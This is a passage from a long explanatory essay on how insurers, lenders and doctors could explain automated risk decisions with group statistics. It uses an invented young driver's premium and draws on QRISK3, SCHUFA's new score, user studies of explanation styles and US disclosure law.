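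Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, show that the second range is meaningless. Hart and colleagues took a standard formula for the uncertainty of a group's rate and entered a group size of 1 while keeping the rate at 35%, but the reoffending rate in a sample of one person can only be 0% or 100%. The formula is also inaccurate for such small samples, and changing the sample size doesn't turn an estimate of the group's average into an estimate of one member's risk.

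No other formula would have worked either, because data with one outcome per person cannot show whether the members of a group share a risk or differ completely. Imrey and Dawid imagine two populations. In one, everybody has a 60% chance of reoffending. In the other, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and 40% never will. If two people are drawn at random from either population, there is a 36% chance that both reoffend, a 48% chance that only one does and a 16% chance that neither does. The two populations also give matching results for larger samples.

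Imrey and Dawid therefore separate "individualized" risk, the average for people with the same recorded characteristics, from individual risk, which belongs to one person. Enough data can make an estimate of individualized risk as precise as anyone likes, but estimating individual risk requires repeated observations of the same person, such as a patient's record of migraines. The GLM's range of 0.142 to 0.175 describes the average for drivers with the same three features as the driver, and his own rate could lie well outside it.

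They are right about the statistics, and courts can benefit from telling high-risk groups from low-risk ones without knowing anyone's individual risk. But their method of narrowing the group ranges needs some care. They fitted a model that assumes equal steps between the nine categories, much as a GLM assumes that factors multiply, and the range for the fifth category shrank to 27% to 35%. The recorded rate of 35.3% is at the very edge of that range. All nine people in the highest category reoffended, but the model's range for that category stops at 89%. Nine people are too few to prove much, but the mismatch is another sign that a narrow range may depend on an assumption.

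A group's rate in one place may also not hold in another. The review *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk* found that rates of violence among people classified as high risk varied substantially, and were higher where violence was more common in the population. It concludes that the evidence does not support assigning people fixed probabilities of violence without local rates. An insurer that buys claim rates from another market should expect a similar problem.

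Car insurers have one advantage over courts because they may observe the same driver for years. But claims are so rare that one driver's record contains little information. If the true claim rates of similar drivers had a standard deviation of half their average, Bühlmann's formula would give the driver's 18-month record a weight of about 6%.

Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, distinguishes two ways of relating people to groups. One starts with a group's rate and applies it to a member, as insurers do when they quote the claims record of a driver's class. The other starts with a probability for each person and checks those probabilities against outcomes in groups, so that about 16% of the people with a forecast of 16% should have a claim. The second approach doesn't require anyone to name the one correct group for a driver, but two sets of forecasts may both pass the check and still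 disagree about the same driver.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Computer scientists call such disagreement predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) measured it in models that predict whether people will reoffend. In one case, a competing model reversed the best model's prediction for 17% of people, though its accuracy was within 1 percentage point of the best model's. In total, 44% of people had a prediction that at least one such model reversed. In one dataset on violent offences, 72.9% of African-Americans had conflicting predictions, compared with 37.2% of white people.

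*Rashomon Capacity* (2022) compared 100 neural networks with similar error and found conflicting predictions for 38% of defendants in a criminal justice dataset and 50% of cases in an education dataset. It attributes these high figures to nearly equal scores for the possible outcomes, which meant a small change could switch the prediction from one outcome to another. Prices don't switch between outcomes in this way, so the measure in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) fits insurance better. It counts people whose estimated risk changes by at least a chosen amount when another equally good model replaces the first.

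The driver already has three estimates: 0.1575 claims a year from the GLM, 0.142 from the GLM with an extra factor for young city drivers, and 0.14 from a decision tree. If all three predicted claims equally well across the portfolio, he would pay 675, 608 or 600 depending on which one the insurer happened to use. The highest and lowest estimates differ by 0.0175, so he would count as affected if the chosen amount were 0.01 claims a year, but not if it were 0.02.

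*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) argues that large disagreements of this kind need not last, because they show where to look for errors. The software collects the cases on which two models differ by more than a set tolerance and separates those where the first model's prediction is higher from those where it is lower. It then compares each model's average prediction for the larger group with the recorded rate. The two averages differ by more than the tolerance, so at least one must miss the recorded rate by more than half the tolerance.

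Suppose that for 3,000 policy-years a GLM predicts 0.13 claims a year and a neural network predicts 0.10. The recorded claims total 315, or 0.105 a year. The software lowers the GLM's estimates for these drivers by 0.025 and looks for the next disagreement. Every correction reduces the model's squared error, which cannot fall below zero, so the process must end.

In Roth and Tolbert's example, about 34,000 records and 800 rounds bring two models within 0.05 of each other for 95% of people. That may be close enough for hospital readmissions, but a difference of 0.05 claims a year changes the driver's premium by 214. By the same formula, a tolerance of 0.01 would take roughly 9.5 million records, far more than his insurer has. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real models might agree sooner, but claims are so rare that the guarantee requires a lot of data. *Reconciling Individual Probability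 Forecasts* also makes clear that the procedure doesn't find anyone's correct probability, so two models can agree about the driver and both be wrong.

A related standard, multicalibration, requires a model's average prediction to match the recorded rate, within a tolerance, in every group on a list. The list can be long and the groups may overlap, but no group can be too small. The driver's GLM would fail this test. If newly licensed and low-mileage drivers are otherwise typical under-25s, it predicts about 0.11 for both groups, but the recorded rates are 0.19 and 0.08. The insurer would have to raise its estimates for newly licensed drivers and lower them for low-mileage drivers. The driver belongs to both groups, and their separate records don't determine how far the two corrections cancel out for him.

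### What to tell the driver about his group

An insurer that picks a comparison group after seeing the rates can justify almost any price, and so can a customer who wants a lower one. Among 100 groups formed at random, about five would have a recorded rate outside the 95% range by luck alone. The insurer should therefore fix its rule for choosing groups in advance, apply it to everyone, and state it. It should also show what other reasonable groups would give. The driver's letter could add:

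> We compared you with drivers who match you on the three facts we use to set your price: your age, living in a city and your recent claim. We make this comparison for every customer. You also belong to two other groups with different claim rates. Under-25s who have held a licence for less than two years averaged 0.19 claims a year, and under-25s who drive a small car less than 5,000 kilometres a year averaged 0.08. You would pay 658 instead of 675 if we had used a standard actuarial rule to combine our estimate with the record of the drivers who match you. The ranges we give are for the average of drivers like you. Your own risk may be higher or lower, and we cannot tell from our records by how much. Your price would have been 600 or 608 under two other models that predict our customers' claims equally well.

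This would not satisfy someone who objects to being judged by other people's records at all, but it would give the driver a better argument than asking to be put in the cheapest group. He could ask why the insurer ignores two facts that clearly affect claims, although he would have to accept that using both might raise his price.

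## Which systems already report such statistics?

The driver's letter is invented, but doctors in Britain already give patients some of the same kind of information. The QRISK3 calculator estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. Patient.info's *Cardiovascular risk assessment* advises doctors to repeat the estimate every five years, except for people who are 85 or over, already have cardiovascular disease or are at high risk.

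### QRISK3, a heart-risk calculator

*Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle, 2017) describes the data behind the calculator. The researchers used the records of 7.89 million patients aged 25 to 84 from 981 general practices in England, then tested the result on another 2.67 million patients from 328 other practices. None of these patients had heart disease or a prescription for cholesterol-lowering statins at the start of the study.

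The inputs include age, sex, ethnicity, postcode, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol and about a dozen medical conditions. The model is a Cox proportional hazards model, which works much like the insurer's GLM: each risk factor multiplies the rate at which people fall ill. The ten-year risk is

risk = 1 − Sᵐ

where S is the share of healthy people of the same age, sex and ethnicity who stay well for ten years, and m is the product of the patient's multipliers. Take an invented patient whose healthy counterparts have a 4% risk, so that S is 0.96. If smoking and high blood pressure together triple the rate, her risk is 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5%.

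The calculator would show her the 11.5% risk and restate it as about 12 people in a crowd of 100 with the same risk factors. It would compare this with the 4% risk for a healthy woman of her age and ethnicity, and give the ratio of 2.9. It would also give her a "heart age", the age at which a healthy woman of her ethnicity would have the same risk.

QRISK's website describes the result as the average risk of people with the same risk factors, but the figure of 12 people is the model's estimate of that average, not a count. Even 7.89 million records would contain few women who matched her on every input, just as the insurer had only 11 policy-years for drivers who matched the invented driver on everything. The result also comes without a range. With this much data the chance error would usually be small, but the estimate can still be wrong for people unlike those in the records. QRISK3 systematically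 predicted more disease than occurred among 403,370 volunteers in UK Biobank, who are healthier than the general population.

Comparing people with a healthy person makes most of them look bad. *Investigating the Agreement Between Cardiovascular Disease Risk Calculators* reports that the average heart age is higher than the average real age in every age band. An insurer could produce the same effect by comparing drivers with the base class. The invented driver's expected claims are 3.15 times those of the base class but only 2.6 times the average for all drivers. The healthy comparison is useful to a patient who wants to know how much she might gain by giving up smoking, but she needs the average to find out whether she is unusual.

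The rule for turning the score into a decision is unusually open. Doctors consider a score of 10% or more high risk, a threshold that came from economic modelling of when to offer treatment. A patient who scores 11.5% can see that she is only just above it.

### Asking what happened to similar patients

Researchers built QRISK3 in advance to answer one question. Longhurst, Harrington and Shah (2014) proposed a more general tool in *A 'Green Button' for Using Aggregate Patient Data at the Point of Care*. A doctor without good trial evidence would press a button in the hospital's record system and see what had happened to similar patients.

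*Evidence-Based Medicine in the EMR Era* (Frankovich, Longhurst and Sutherland, 2011) describes a precedent at Stanford. A 13-year-old girl with lupus was at risk of a blood clot, and her doctors could find no study to guide them on whether to give her a preventive drug. They searched the hospital's records and found 98 children with lupus, 10 of whom had developed clots. Clots were more common among children with complications like hers, so she got the drug. The search took less than four hours. Ten cases in 98 give a 95% range of roughly 5% to 18%, and the group with her complications was smaller still, so her doctors knew they were relying on thin evidence.

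Stanford later turned this into a consultation service. A doctor sent in a question, specialists translated it into a search of the records, and the doctor received a written report on the matching patients and their outcomes. Callahan and colleagues (2021) described the first 100 requests in *Using Aggregate Patient Data at the Bedside via an On-Demand Consultation Service*. The company Atropos Health grew out of this work and sells similar reports.

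Such a report can contain nearly everything on the list of seven parts, because the answer comes from counting recorded outcomes. It is harder to interpret when the question is which treatment to use, because doctors don't choose treatments at random. Patients who got a drug may have done worse because they were sicker to begin with. Specialists also have to choose a reference class for each request. The report goes to the doctor, who may not pass the figures on.

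### How a credit score ranks against other people's

American lenders give out a statistic about other people much more routinely. Under the federal risk-based pricing rule, a lender that offers worse terms to some customers because of their credit reports generally has to tell them so. The lender can instead send every applicant a notice with their credit score and how it compares with other people's (12 CFR 1022.74). The notice can show the comparison as a bar graph with at least six bars, each giving the percentage of people in one range of scores, or as a sentence saying, for example, that the applicant's score is higher than those of 40% of consumers.

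This gives a person's rank but not their risk. An applicant in the lowest fifth cannot tell whether 3% or 30% of people with similar scores fail to repay. The invented driver's insurer could truthfully write that his expected claims are higher than those of 99.6% of its drivers, since only 400 of its 100,000 policy-years have all three of his features. That statement sounds alarming, but he has about an 85% chance of a year without a claim. The statement would be just as true if each feature raised expected claims by only 1%.

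### SCHUFA's new score

SCHUFA, a private company, is Germany's largest credit bureau and has data on about 68 million people. It introduced a new score on 17 March 2026. Huertas (2026) says in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that the new score reduces about 250 data attributes to 12 criteria. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score. *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026) lists the points for each criterion.

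| Criterion | Points | What earns the most |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100 to 264 | None on record |
| Enquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0 to 117 | Staying with the same bank (three or more get 0) |
| Enquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0 to 99 | None or one |
| Time at current address | 0 to 94 | 20 years or more |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0 to 81 | The older the better |
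| Age of oldest bank contract | 0 to 69 | 20 years or more |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 0 to 66 | None |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0 to 61 | No loan, or at most three years left |
| Property loan | 0 to 55 | Having one |
| Identity check | 0 to 38 | Completed |
| Age of newest credit line | 0 to 36 | No credit line, or one over two years old |
| Instalment loan record | 0 to 19 | A loan repaid properly |

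The maximum score is 999 points, and people can work out their own scores by adding up their points. SCHUFA gives no score to anyone with an unresolved payment default, and instead tells the company asking about them that there is a default.

Few pricing or credit models are this easy to check. If the invented driver lived in Germany and had opened his first account with an overdraft at 18, he would get 23 points for it now and could not get the full 69 until he was 38. Age is not a criterion, but he can see exactly how being young lowers his score. Jäger reports that SCHUFA answered this complaint by saying that two thirds of 18- to 25-year-olds have a score in the "good" or "outstanding" class.

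He could not see whether the points are justified. SCHUFA explains the criterion by saying that people who have kept to their contracts for a long time have shown that they handle money responsibly. Someone whose oldest bank contract is a year old gets 12 points, and someone with no bank contract gets 18, because a person without an account can't overdraw it. Both reasons are plausible, but SCHUFA gives no default rates to support them. In her lecture slides *Umbruch in der Score-Welt*, the law professor Blasek (2025) imagines the company answering questions about a criterion with "our statistics say", and asks whether this only leads from one black box to the next.

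She also points out that a person who opens three accounts or cards within 28 days gets 82 points for that criterion, while someone who spreads them over three months gets none. SCHUFA counts enquiries within 28 days as one, which Huertas describes as a fairness adjustment for people who compare offers. If so, part of the difference in points comes from a policy choice rather than repayment records, and the points table does not show how much.

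SCHUFA could easily add a default rate to its scores. In many credit scorecards, a fixed increase in points halves the odds of default. Suppose SCHUFA's points work this way, and a person with no payment defaults has a 4% risk. An otherwise identical person who resolved a default two years ago scores 112 points lower. That person's risk is about 8% if every 100 points halve the odds, or about 16% if every 50 points do. If SCHUFA published how many points halve the odds, and the default rate at any one score, people could convert their points into a risk.

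SCHUFA's older score was closer to a risk figure. It was a percentage, 99.62% in Blasek's example, which SCHUFA presented as the probability that a person would meet their obligations. People could not see how SCHUFA calculated it. SCHUFA now shows people how it calculates their score but no longer gives them the probability. It says it dropped percentages for clarity, and points are easier to add up.

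SCHUFA evidently has data on repayment outcomes. On a page about a separate measure, its "orientation value", it writes that a person's risk depends on how often payments in their peer group have defaulted, but it gives no rate for any group. SCHUFA's *Risiko- und Kredit-Kompass* (2022) does report that borrowers nationwide properly repaid 97.9% of consumer loans, but a person with 695 points cannot tell from this whether people with that score repay more or less reliably than average.

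vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations, includes a complaint from a man who scored 695 points although he had more than 300,000 euros available and no debts. Others asked which factors had lowered their scores and received only general replies. The federation selected striking cases, so they do not show how common such problems are. According to SCHUFA's own figures, reported by Huertas, 83% of people stayed in the same score class, 9% moved up and 8% moved down. The man can see from the points table how he could score 695, because savings are not among the 12 criteria, but he cannot see whether 1% or 10% of people with that score default.

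Companies also do not always use the published score. SCHUFA said about 25% of its score customers were using it, and expected about 50% to do so by the end of 2026. Companies can keep using the older scores until the end of 2028. According to Hesse's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026), journalists at the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported in September 2026 that SCHUFA also offers other models, including a separate mortgage score. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that SCHUFA rejected the accusation that it was less transparent than it claimed. Schaaf's *Schufa* (2026) reports that the company has been legally required since 20 November 2026 to disclose what influences its score most.

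### The four systems against the full list

| Part of a full report | QRISK3 | Stanford reports | US score notice | SCHUFA's new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting subset and rule | Described, but not counted | Yes | No | No |
| Size of the subset | Only the whole study, in the paper | Yes | No | No |
| Outcomes in the subset | Predicted, not recorded | Yes | No | No |
| Figures for everyone else | A healthy person, not the average | Depends on the question | Scores, not defaults | One national repayment rate, published separately |
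| Uncertainty | No | Yes | No | No |
| Age and source of the data | In the paper | Yes | Only for the person's own score | Only for the person's own data |
| Steps to the decision | The 10% threshold is public | The doctor decides | No | All the points, but not the lender's cut-off |

### Claim records in car insurance

Car insurers publish some claim statistics about cars and places, but not about people. In the United States, the Highway Loss Data Institute, which insurers fund, publishes insurance losses by make and model, compared with the average for all vehicles. The German insurers' association, GDV, sorts car models and registration districts into classes each year according to their claims, and drivers can look up their own classes. The invented driver could learn from such tables whether claims are high for his car model or his city, but not how often other 22-year-olds with a recent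 claim make another.

There is no well-known case of an insurer that shows each customer the claim rate of comparable drivers, but one may exist. Quotes and renewal letters are private, so a small insurer could print such a figure without anyone outside the company writing about it.

### What the working cases have in common

The medical systems suggest a pattern in which the methods are simple enough to explain, researchers have published the data or the method, and the people who run the systems don't earn more when the figure is high. The rule list for stroke described earlier also came from medicine.

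SCHUFA's score involves less arithmetic than QRISK3 but still comes without default rates, so using a simple model doesn't ensure that the statistics are published. A commercial interest doesn't always prevent publication, since insurers pay for the American tables of losses by car model. But those tables combine many companies' claims, so they show little about any one company's prices.

Whether a system reports its statistics may depend more on who makes the decision. A QRISK3 score helps a patient decide whether to take a statin, a Stanford report helps a doctor choose a treatment, and the American loss tables can help a buyer choose a car. In each case, the statistics would be useless if the person deciding couldn't see them. A credit score helps a lender decide about an applicant, and the lender can use it even if the applicant sees only points or a rank. These are only a few cases,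 and the distinction isn't strict, since SCHUFA's points do help people improve their scores.

A lender may not need a simple model to report such statistics. It can take everyone who scored between 690 and 700 three years ago and count how many defaulted, whether the score came from 12 additions or a neural network. That count would supply the outcomes missing from both the American notice and SCHUFA's table.

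## How do people judge a statistical explanation?

Researchers usually test explanations of automated decisions by describing a case to volunteers and asking them about it. Their questions cover three outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people feel that the decision is fair, whether they understand it, and whether they can tell when it is wrong. The invented driver might find his letter fair without noticing that the insurer had put somebody else's claim on his record, or he might understand every line and still resent the price.

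### Four explanations for Sarah

Binns and colleagues ran the study closest to this subject, the one with Sarah, the 35-year-old who missed the cheapest tier of car insurance. They wrote four styles of explanation for cases like hers:

- Input influence is a feature attribution.
- Sensitivity gives a counterfactual explanation for each feature in turn.
- The case-based style describes the most similar past customer, Claire, and her one accident.
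- The demographic style gives the results for people of the same age, gender, income level or occupation.

In the first of three studies, 19 people in a small British city talked through 15 cases about loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. In the second, 325 people online each rated 12 cases, either all with the same style of explanation or all with none. In the third, 65 people read about applicants who had received unfavourable decisions from four lenders or four insurers, each of which explained its decisions in a different style. On a five-point scale, participants rated whether they agreed with the decision, understood the process, thought the factors appropriate, found the process fair and thought the person deserved the result.

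The style of explanation made little difference to people who saw only one style, except in their ratings of the factors used and, in the loan cases, of the fairness of the process. The loan result was only just significant (p = 0.046), and with five questions and four kinds of case, chance alone would produce about one result like it. People who could compare the styles rated the case-based style below the sensitivity style on the fairness of the process and the appropriateness of the factors, and in the loan cases also on whether the applicant deserved the refusal.

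Binns and colleagues suggest that people who keep seeing one style of explanation get used to it and start judging the facts of each case instead. If so, a driver with a single renewal letter may react mostly to the price and the factors behind it, while someone collecting quotes from several insurers would notice the style more.

These results are limited evidence of how people judge statistical grounds. The text about Claire mentioned thousands of similar past cases but gave the outcome of only one, and the demographic figures described broad categories rather than drivers like Sarah. People who disliked the case-based style may have disliked only the anecdote, and might rate a record of 400 policy-years more highly. Even so, several interviewees objected to statistics as such, so the record might not help. One complained of "reducing a human being to a percentage", and another said of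 a man the system had compared with others, "he isn't the same person".

Interviewees also complained about what the statistics left out. The interviewee who didn't know how many previous customers a decision was based on needed a count. Another learned that 1.5% of women had had their accounts frozen and replied, "That gives you nothing". Interviewees were more willing to accept a refusal if the explanation included a realistic alternative, such as asking for a smaller loan.

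The study has clear limits. The cases were hypothetical, so nobody stood to lose money, and the researchers wrote the explanations themselves instead of taking them from a real model. All the participants were in the UK, and the 19 interviewees came from an affluent, university-dominated city.

### When people can see the count

Dodge and colleagues generated the same four styles of explanation from a real model that predicted reoffending in Broward County. Their case-based version is much closer to statistical grounds. Where possible, it gives the number of past defendants with identical recorded features and the percentage of them whose outcome matched the prediction. Each of 160 American crowdworkers rated the fairness of six predictions on a seven-point scale.

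The case-based style again came last, though narrowly. After the researchers allowed for people's existing views on machine learning and on the use of race, it scored below input influence (p = 0.06) and the demographic style (p = 0.08), but neither difference reached the usual 0.05 threshold. One participant objected that the software had compared a defendant with "only 22 other identical individuals", of whom little more than half had reoffended.

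If 12 of 22 identical defendants reoffended, the 95% range for the rate runs from about 32% to 76%. In 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of the identical defendants had done what the model predicted. People reasonably rated the explanation lower when the evidence it showed was weak, but they might not have objected to a group of 4,000.

The statistics also led people to question the underlying data. Almost all the participants who did so had seen the case-based or demographic style of explanation. One suspected that the real rate at which African Americans did not reoffend was higher than the data showed. Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to be able to ask whether the data are accurate.

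### What people miss in a loan refusal

Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021), in *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*, instead added each explanation to the ones before it. They trained a model on home loan applications and showed volunteers applicants the model had refused. Their pilot had 58 participants, and the main study, *There Is Not Enough Information* (Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski, 2022), had 397 in four groups. "Informed" in the table is the average rating, out of 5, of whether the company had given adequate information and explanation.

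| What people saw | Informed | Trustworthy | Wanted more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the refusal | 2.71 | 3.01 | 79% |
| Also the factors and the applicant's details | 2.93 | 3.10 | 46% |
| Also a ranking of the factors by importance | 3.30 | 3.43 | 37% |
| Also three changes that would have led to approval | 3.68 | 3.51 | 22% |

More information made people feel better informed, and they trusted the system somewhat more. None of the four versions showed how often past borrowers had repaid, although some participants asked for something close to that. Among those who saw only the factors, 23% wanted to know why the company used these factors and not others, and some who saw the ranking asked why the factors were in that order. Default rates for each factor would be an obvious answer, but they would not satisfy someone who thinks gender has no place in a loan decision.

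Insurance customers seem to care about the same things. *Discrimination and AI in insurance* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 999 people in the Netherlands. Respondents considered a pricing practice fairer if they could influence the premium and less fair if the factor used seemed illogical. Some Dutch insurers have charged drivers more if their house number included a letter, as in 10A. Claims data might convince these drivers that the surcharge is not arbitrary, but they still couldn't do much about their address. The survey's five research questions did not include whether evidence would change people's minds.

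Giving reasons can make a decision seem fairer, even without figures. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, report this effect from a test with 4,250 people and three kinds of public decision. It is not yet known whether statistics work as well as other reasons.

### Feeling informed and being informed

Understanding and perceived fairness are only loosely related. The correlation between understanding the process and finding it fair was 0.40 in Binns and colleagues' data and 0.23 in the loan pilot, which was not statistically significant with 58 people. Both studies measured understanding by asking people whether they understood. *Why should I trust you?* (Nizette, Hammedi and colleagues, 2024) also relied on self-assessment. In its two consumer experiments on AI recommendations, people given more detailed explanations felt they understood better,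 although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

Experiments that check understanding give more modest results. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared no explanation with feature importance scores and two kinds of counterfactual, one giving a single value and the other a range. Only the counterfactual with a range significantly improved people's understanding of the model compared with no explanation. This is mildly encouraging for insurers worried about printing ranges, although a range of possible changes is not a margin of error.

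In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), people made parole decisions using AI recommendations and charts showing how biased those recommendations were. They correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. The researchers call this a high degree of understanding, but people still misread the charts more than a third of the time. The charts also made the tool less usable.

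### Can people spot a wrong decision?

Dodge and colleagues had expected case-based explanations to reveal the predictions that flipped when only the defendant's race changed. Participants did rate these predictions as less fair than others. This gap was larger with the sensitivity style than with input influence (p = 0.02), but the evidence for the case-based style was weaker (p = 0.07). The sensitivity style has an advantage here because participants read directly that a different race would have changed the result. Even so, this information had little effect on the third of participants who considered race a fair or neutral factor.

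A more worrying result comes from *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026). They built a model that predicts that every Black man will fail the American bar exam and everyone else will pass, then asked 83 people to use it to judge eight candidates. One group saw each candidate's profile and the prediction, and a second also saw accuracy statistics. A third group saw all of this, plus charts of the candidate's scores and the three most similar past candidates with their real exam results.

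Everything in the explanations was true, but nobody in any group worked out the model's rule. The group given the most information agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the other groups. When its members made a mistake, they had followed the model 89% of the time, compared with 75% for the others. They also reported more trust in the model than the group given the least information. In the group given the least, 12 of 28 people noticed a possible problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups.

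The misleading package included similar cases with real outcomes, which is direct evidence against assuming that recorded outcomes protect people. The experiment cannot show how much these cases contributed, because the same group also saw the charts. It also matters which outcomes the researchers picked. Their model was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everybody would have been right 94.8% of the time, so more of the Black men in the data passed than failed. The three similar cases, chosen for their matching profiles, concealed this. A report on how many people the model had predicted to fail, and how they actually did, would have shown it in one line.

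Examples can also mislead people who make decisions with an AI system's help. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, describe an earlier experiment on stock trading in which people followed a confident but mistaken system more often with example-based explanations than with rules or feature scores. In their own study, 288 people decided eight loan applications. Counterfactual explanations improved overall accuracy, although participants found them less understandable.

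There is reasonably good evidence on perceived fairness but little on understanding. The evidence on spotting errors comes mostly from people judging somebody else's case. None of these experiments gave people the full record of a comparison group, planted a mistake in it and counted who found it, though the driver would need to find such mistakes.

### How to word the figures

Research on communicating risk offers some guidance, though most of it is about medicine and reasoning puzzles rather than prices. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed in the 1990s that people reason better about test results when they get counts of cases within one group, called natural frequencies, instead of percentages.

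Suppose a bank freezes accounts on suspicion of money laundering, and 0.1% of its customers launder money. Its system freezes the accounts of 90% of the launderers and 1% of everyone else. In natural frequencies, 10 of every 10,000 customers launder money, and the bank freezes 9 of their accounts and about 100 accounts that belong to innocent people. Only 9 of the 109 frozen accounts belong to launderers, but many people who saw the percentages would conclude that a customer with a frozen account is probably guilty.

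The insurer could truthfully tell the driver that people like him make 135% more claims than its other drivers. It could also say that 100 drivers like him make about 14 claims a year, and 100 other drivers about 6. The second version gives the size of the risk as well as the ratio, and it uses the same base of 100 for both groups, so he doesn't have to compare 56 in 400 with 5,940 in 99,600. The insurer should still tell him that his group has only 400 drivers. It would be fair to add that about 85 of 100 drivers like him will have no claim this year.

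Longer explanations can also slow people down and leave them less satisfied, as they did in an experiment with 100 people cited in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025). The driver's full letter is long, so the insurer might put the claims comparison and the price on the first page and the relativities on the second. It is less clear how people would react to the ranges in the letter. Correll and colleagues say that disclosing uncertainty still needs testing.

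### Disliked but honest

Even if people rate case-based explanations as less fair, that alone isn't a reason for a company to use another style, because a low rating can be the right response to what an explanation reveals. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested charts that explain biased models. Making the size and direction of each feature's effect explicit improved comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations and awareness of the bias by 0.22, but lowered trust by 0.26. The drop in trust was appropriate because the models were biased, yet a company that chose its explanations by customer satisfaction would have picked the vaguer charts.

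Counterfactual explanations, a popular alternative that suggests what a person could change to get a different decision, can also mislead. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), a study of about 200 people, satisfaction depended most on whether the suggested change seemed feasible and whether people trusted the explanation. Fernandes Machado and Huang used artificial data on monitored drivers to test whether such suggestions would reduce risk. Depending on the method, only 0.2% to 3.8% of the recommendations met their standard of reliability at 80% confidence. A driver who followed one of the others might well get the lower premium, since the model sets it, but his actual risk might not change.

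The interviewee who objected to being a percentage would still object, because he opposes pricing people by group, however large the sample. But an insurer that leaves the counts out of its letter still prices him by group, and he can't see which group or how well its record supports the price.

The insurer can also give the driver both evidence and advice. Next to the claims record, the letter could show how much he would save by correcting a mistake in his record, and that his premium would fall from 675 to 375 when he turns 25 if nothing else changed.

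## What must insurers and lenders disclose by law?

The law usually lets insurers leave the counts out of their letters. Many laws require companies to explain a price or a refusal, but their requirements differ. Some require reasons, meaning the main facts that counted against a person. Others require the logic of the system, meaning how it turned the person's data into a result. A few depend on statistics, meaning the evidence from other people that makes a fact worth using.

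For the invented driver, a reason would be "your recent claim". The logic would be that a recent claim multiplies his expected claims by 1.4. The statistics would be that drivers with a recent claim made 807 claims in 10,000 policy-years, while all other drivers made 5,189 in 90,000.

### Reasons: American credit reports and loans

In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a company to notify a person when it takes "adverse action" against them wholly or partly because of a credit report. In the notice, the company must identify the action, explain how to contact the agency that supplied the report, and tell the person that they can get a free copy and dispute mistakes in it. For insurers, adverse action includes an increase in any charge, but the Act doesn't specify the baseline for new customers, who have no earlier price.

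In *Safeco Insurance Co. of America et al. v. Burr et al* (2007), the US Supreme Court ruled that a first price is an increase if the customer would have paid less had the insurer ignored the credit report. Safeco had sent no notices to new customers because it thought a first price could not be an increase. The Court rejected that reading, but found the mistake too reasonable to count as reckless. GEICO, a large car insurer, had used Ajene Edo's credit score when it offered him a standard policy instead of a cheaper "preferred" one. It sent him no notice because he would have got the same offer with a neutral score, one calculated without his credit history. The Court accepted this approach.

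Suppose the driver's insurer multiplies his price by 0.8 for the best credit scores, by 1 for a neutral score and by 1.1 for a poor one. With a poor score, he would pay 742.50 instead of 675, and the insurer would have to notify him. If a mistake in his credit report gave him a neutral score when he deserved the best one, he would pay 675 instead of 540, but the insurer would not have to notify him.

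The Court acknowledged this gap. It reasoned that only a minority of customers get the best rates, so using those rates as the baseline would mean sending notices to most new customers, who would learn to ignore them like junk mail. An insurer could object to printing claim rates in every letter for the same reason, but the objection is weaker if the insurer gives the figures only to people who ask.

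Since a 2010 amendment, the notice must also include any credit score the company used and the key factors that lowered it. However, the Act defines a credit score as a score that predicts credit behaviour, such as default, so one that an agency built to predict insurance claims may fall outside this requirement. In either case, the customer is not told how often people with similar scores make claims.

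Loan applicants get more detailed reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B. A lender that refuses someone must give the specific main reasons, or tell the applicant how to request them. It can't just say the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary on the rule suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

Under the same commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The lender must name the real reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan. This rule does not require the lender to disclose the default rates that would explain the connection.

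Lenders may need other people's data to choose which reasons to give for a refusal. Under one method in the commentary, the lender picks the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. Another method uses the average for applicants who only just passed. The two methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal, and the lender doesn't have to say in the notice which one it used.

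In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees many lenders, said that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use a complex model they can't explain, and can't substitute the nearest item from a sample checklist. Circulars do not create new law, and the Bureau withdrew dozens of its guidance documents in May 2025. Lenders have this duty with or without the circulars, because the Act and Regulation B make no exception for complex models.

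None of this applies to the driver's premium, because insurance is not credit. Some states add their own requirements, such as Washington's rule on explaining premium increases.

### Logic: the European right to an explanation

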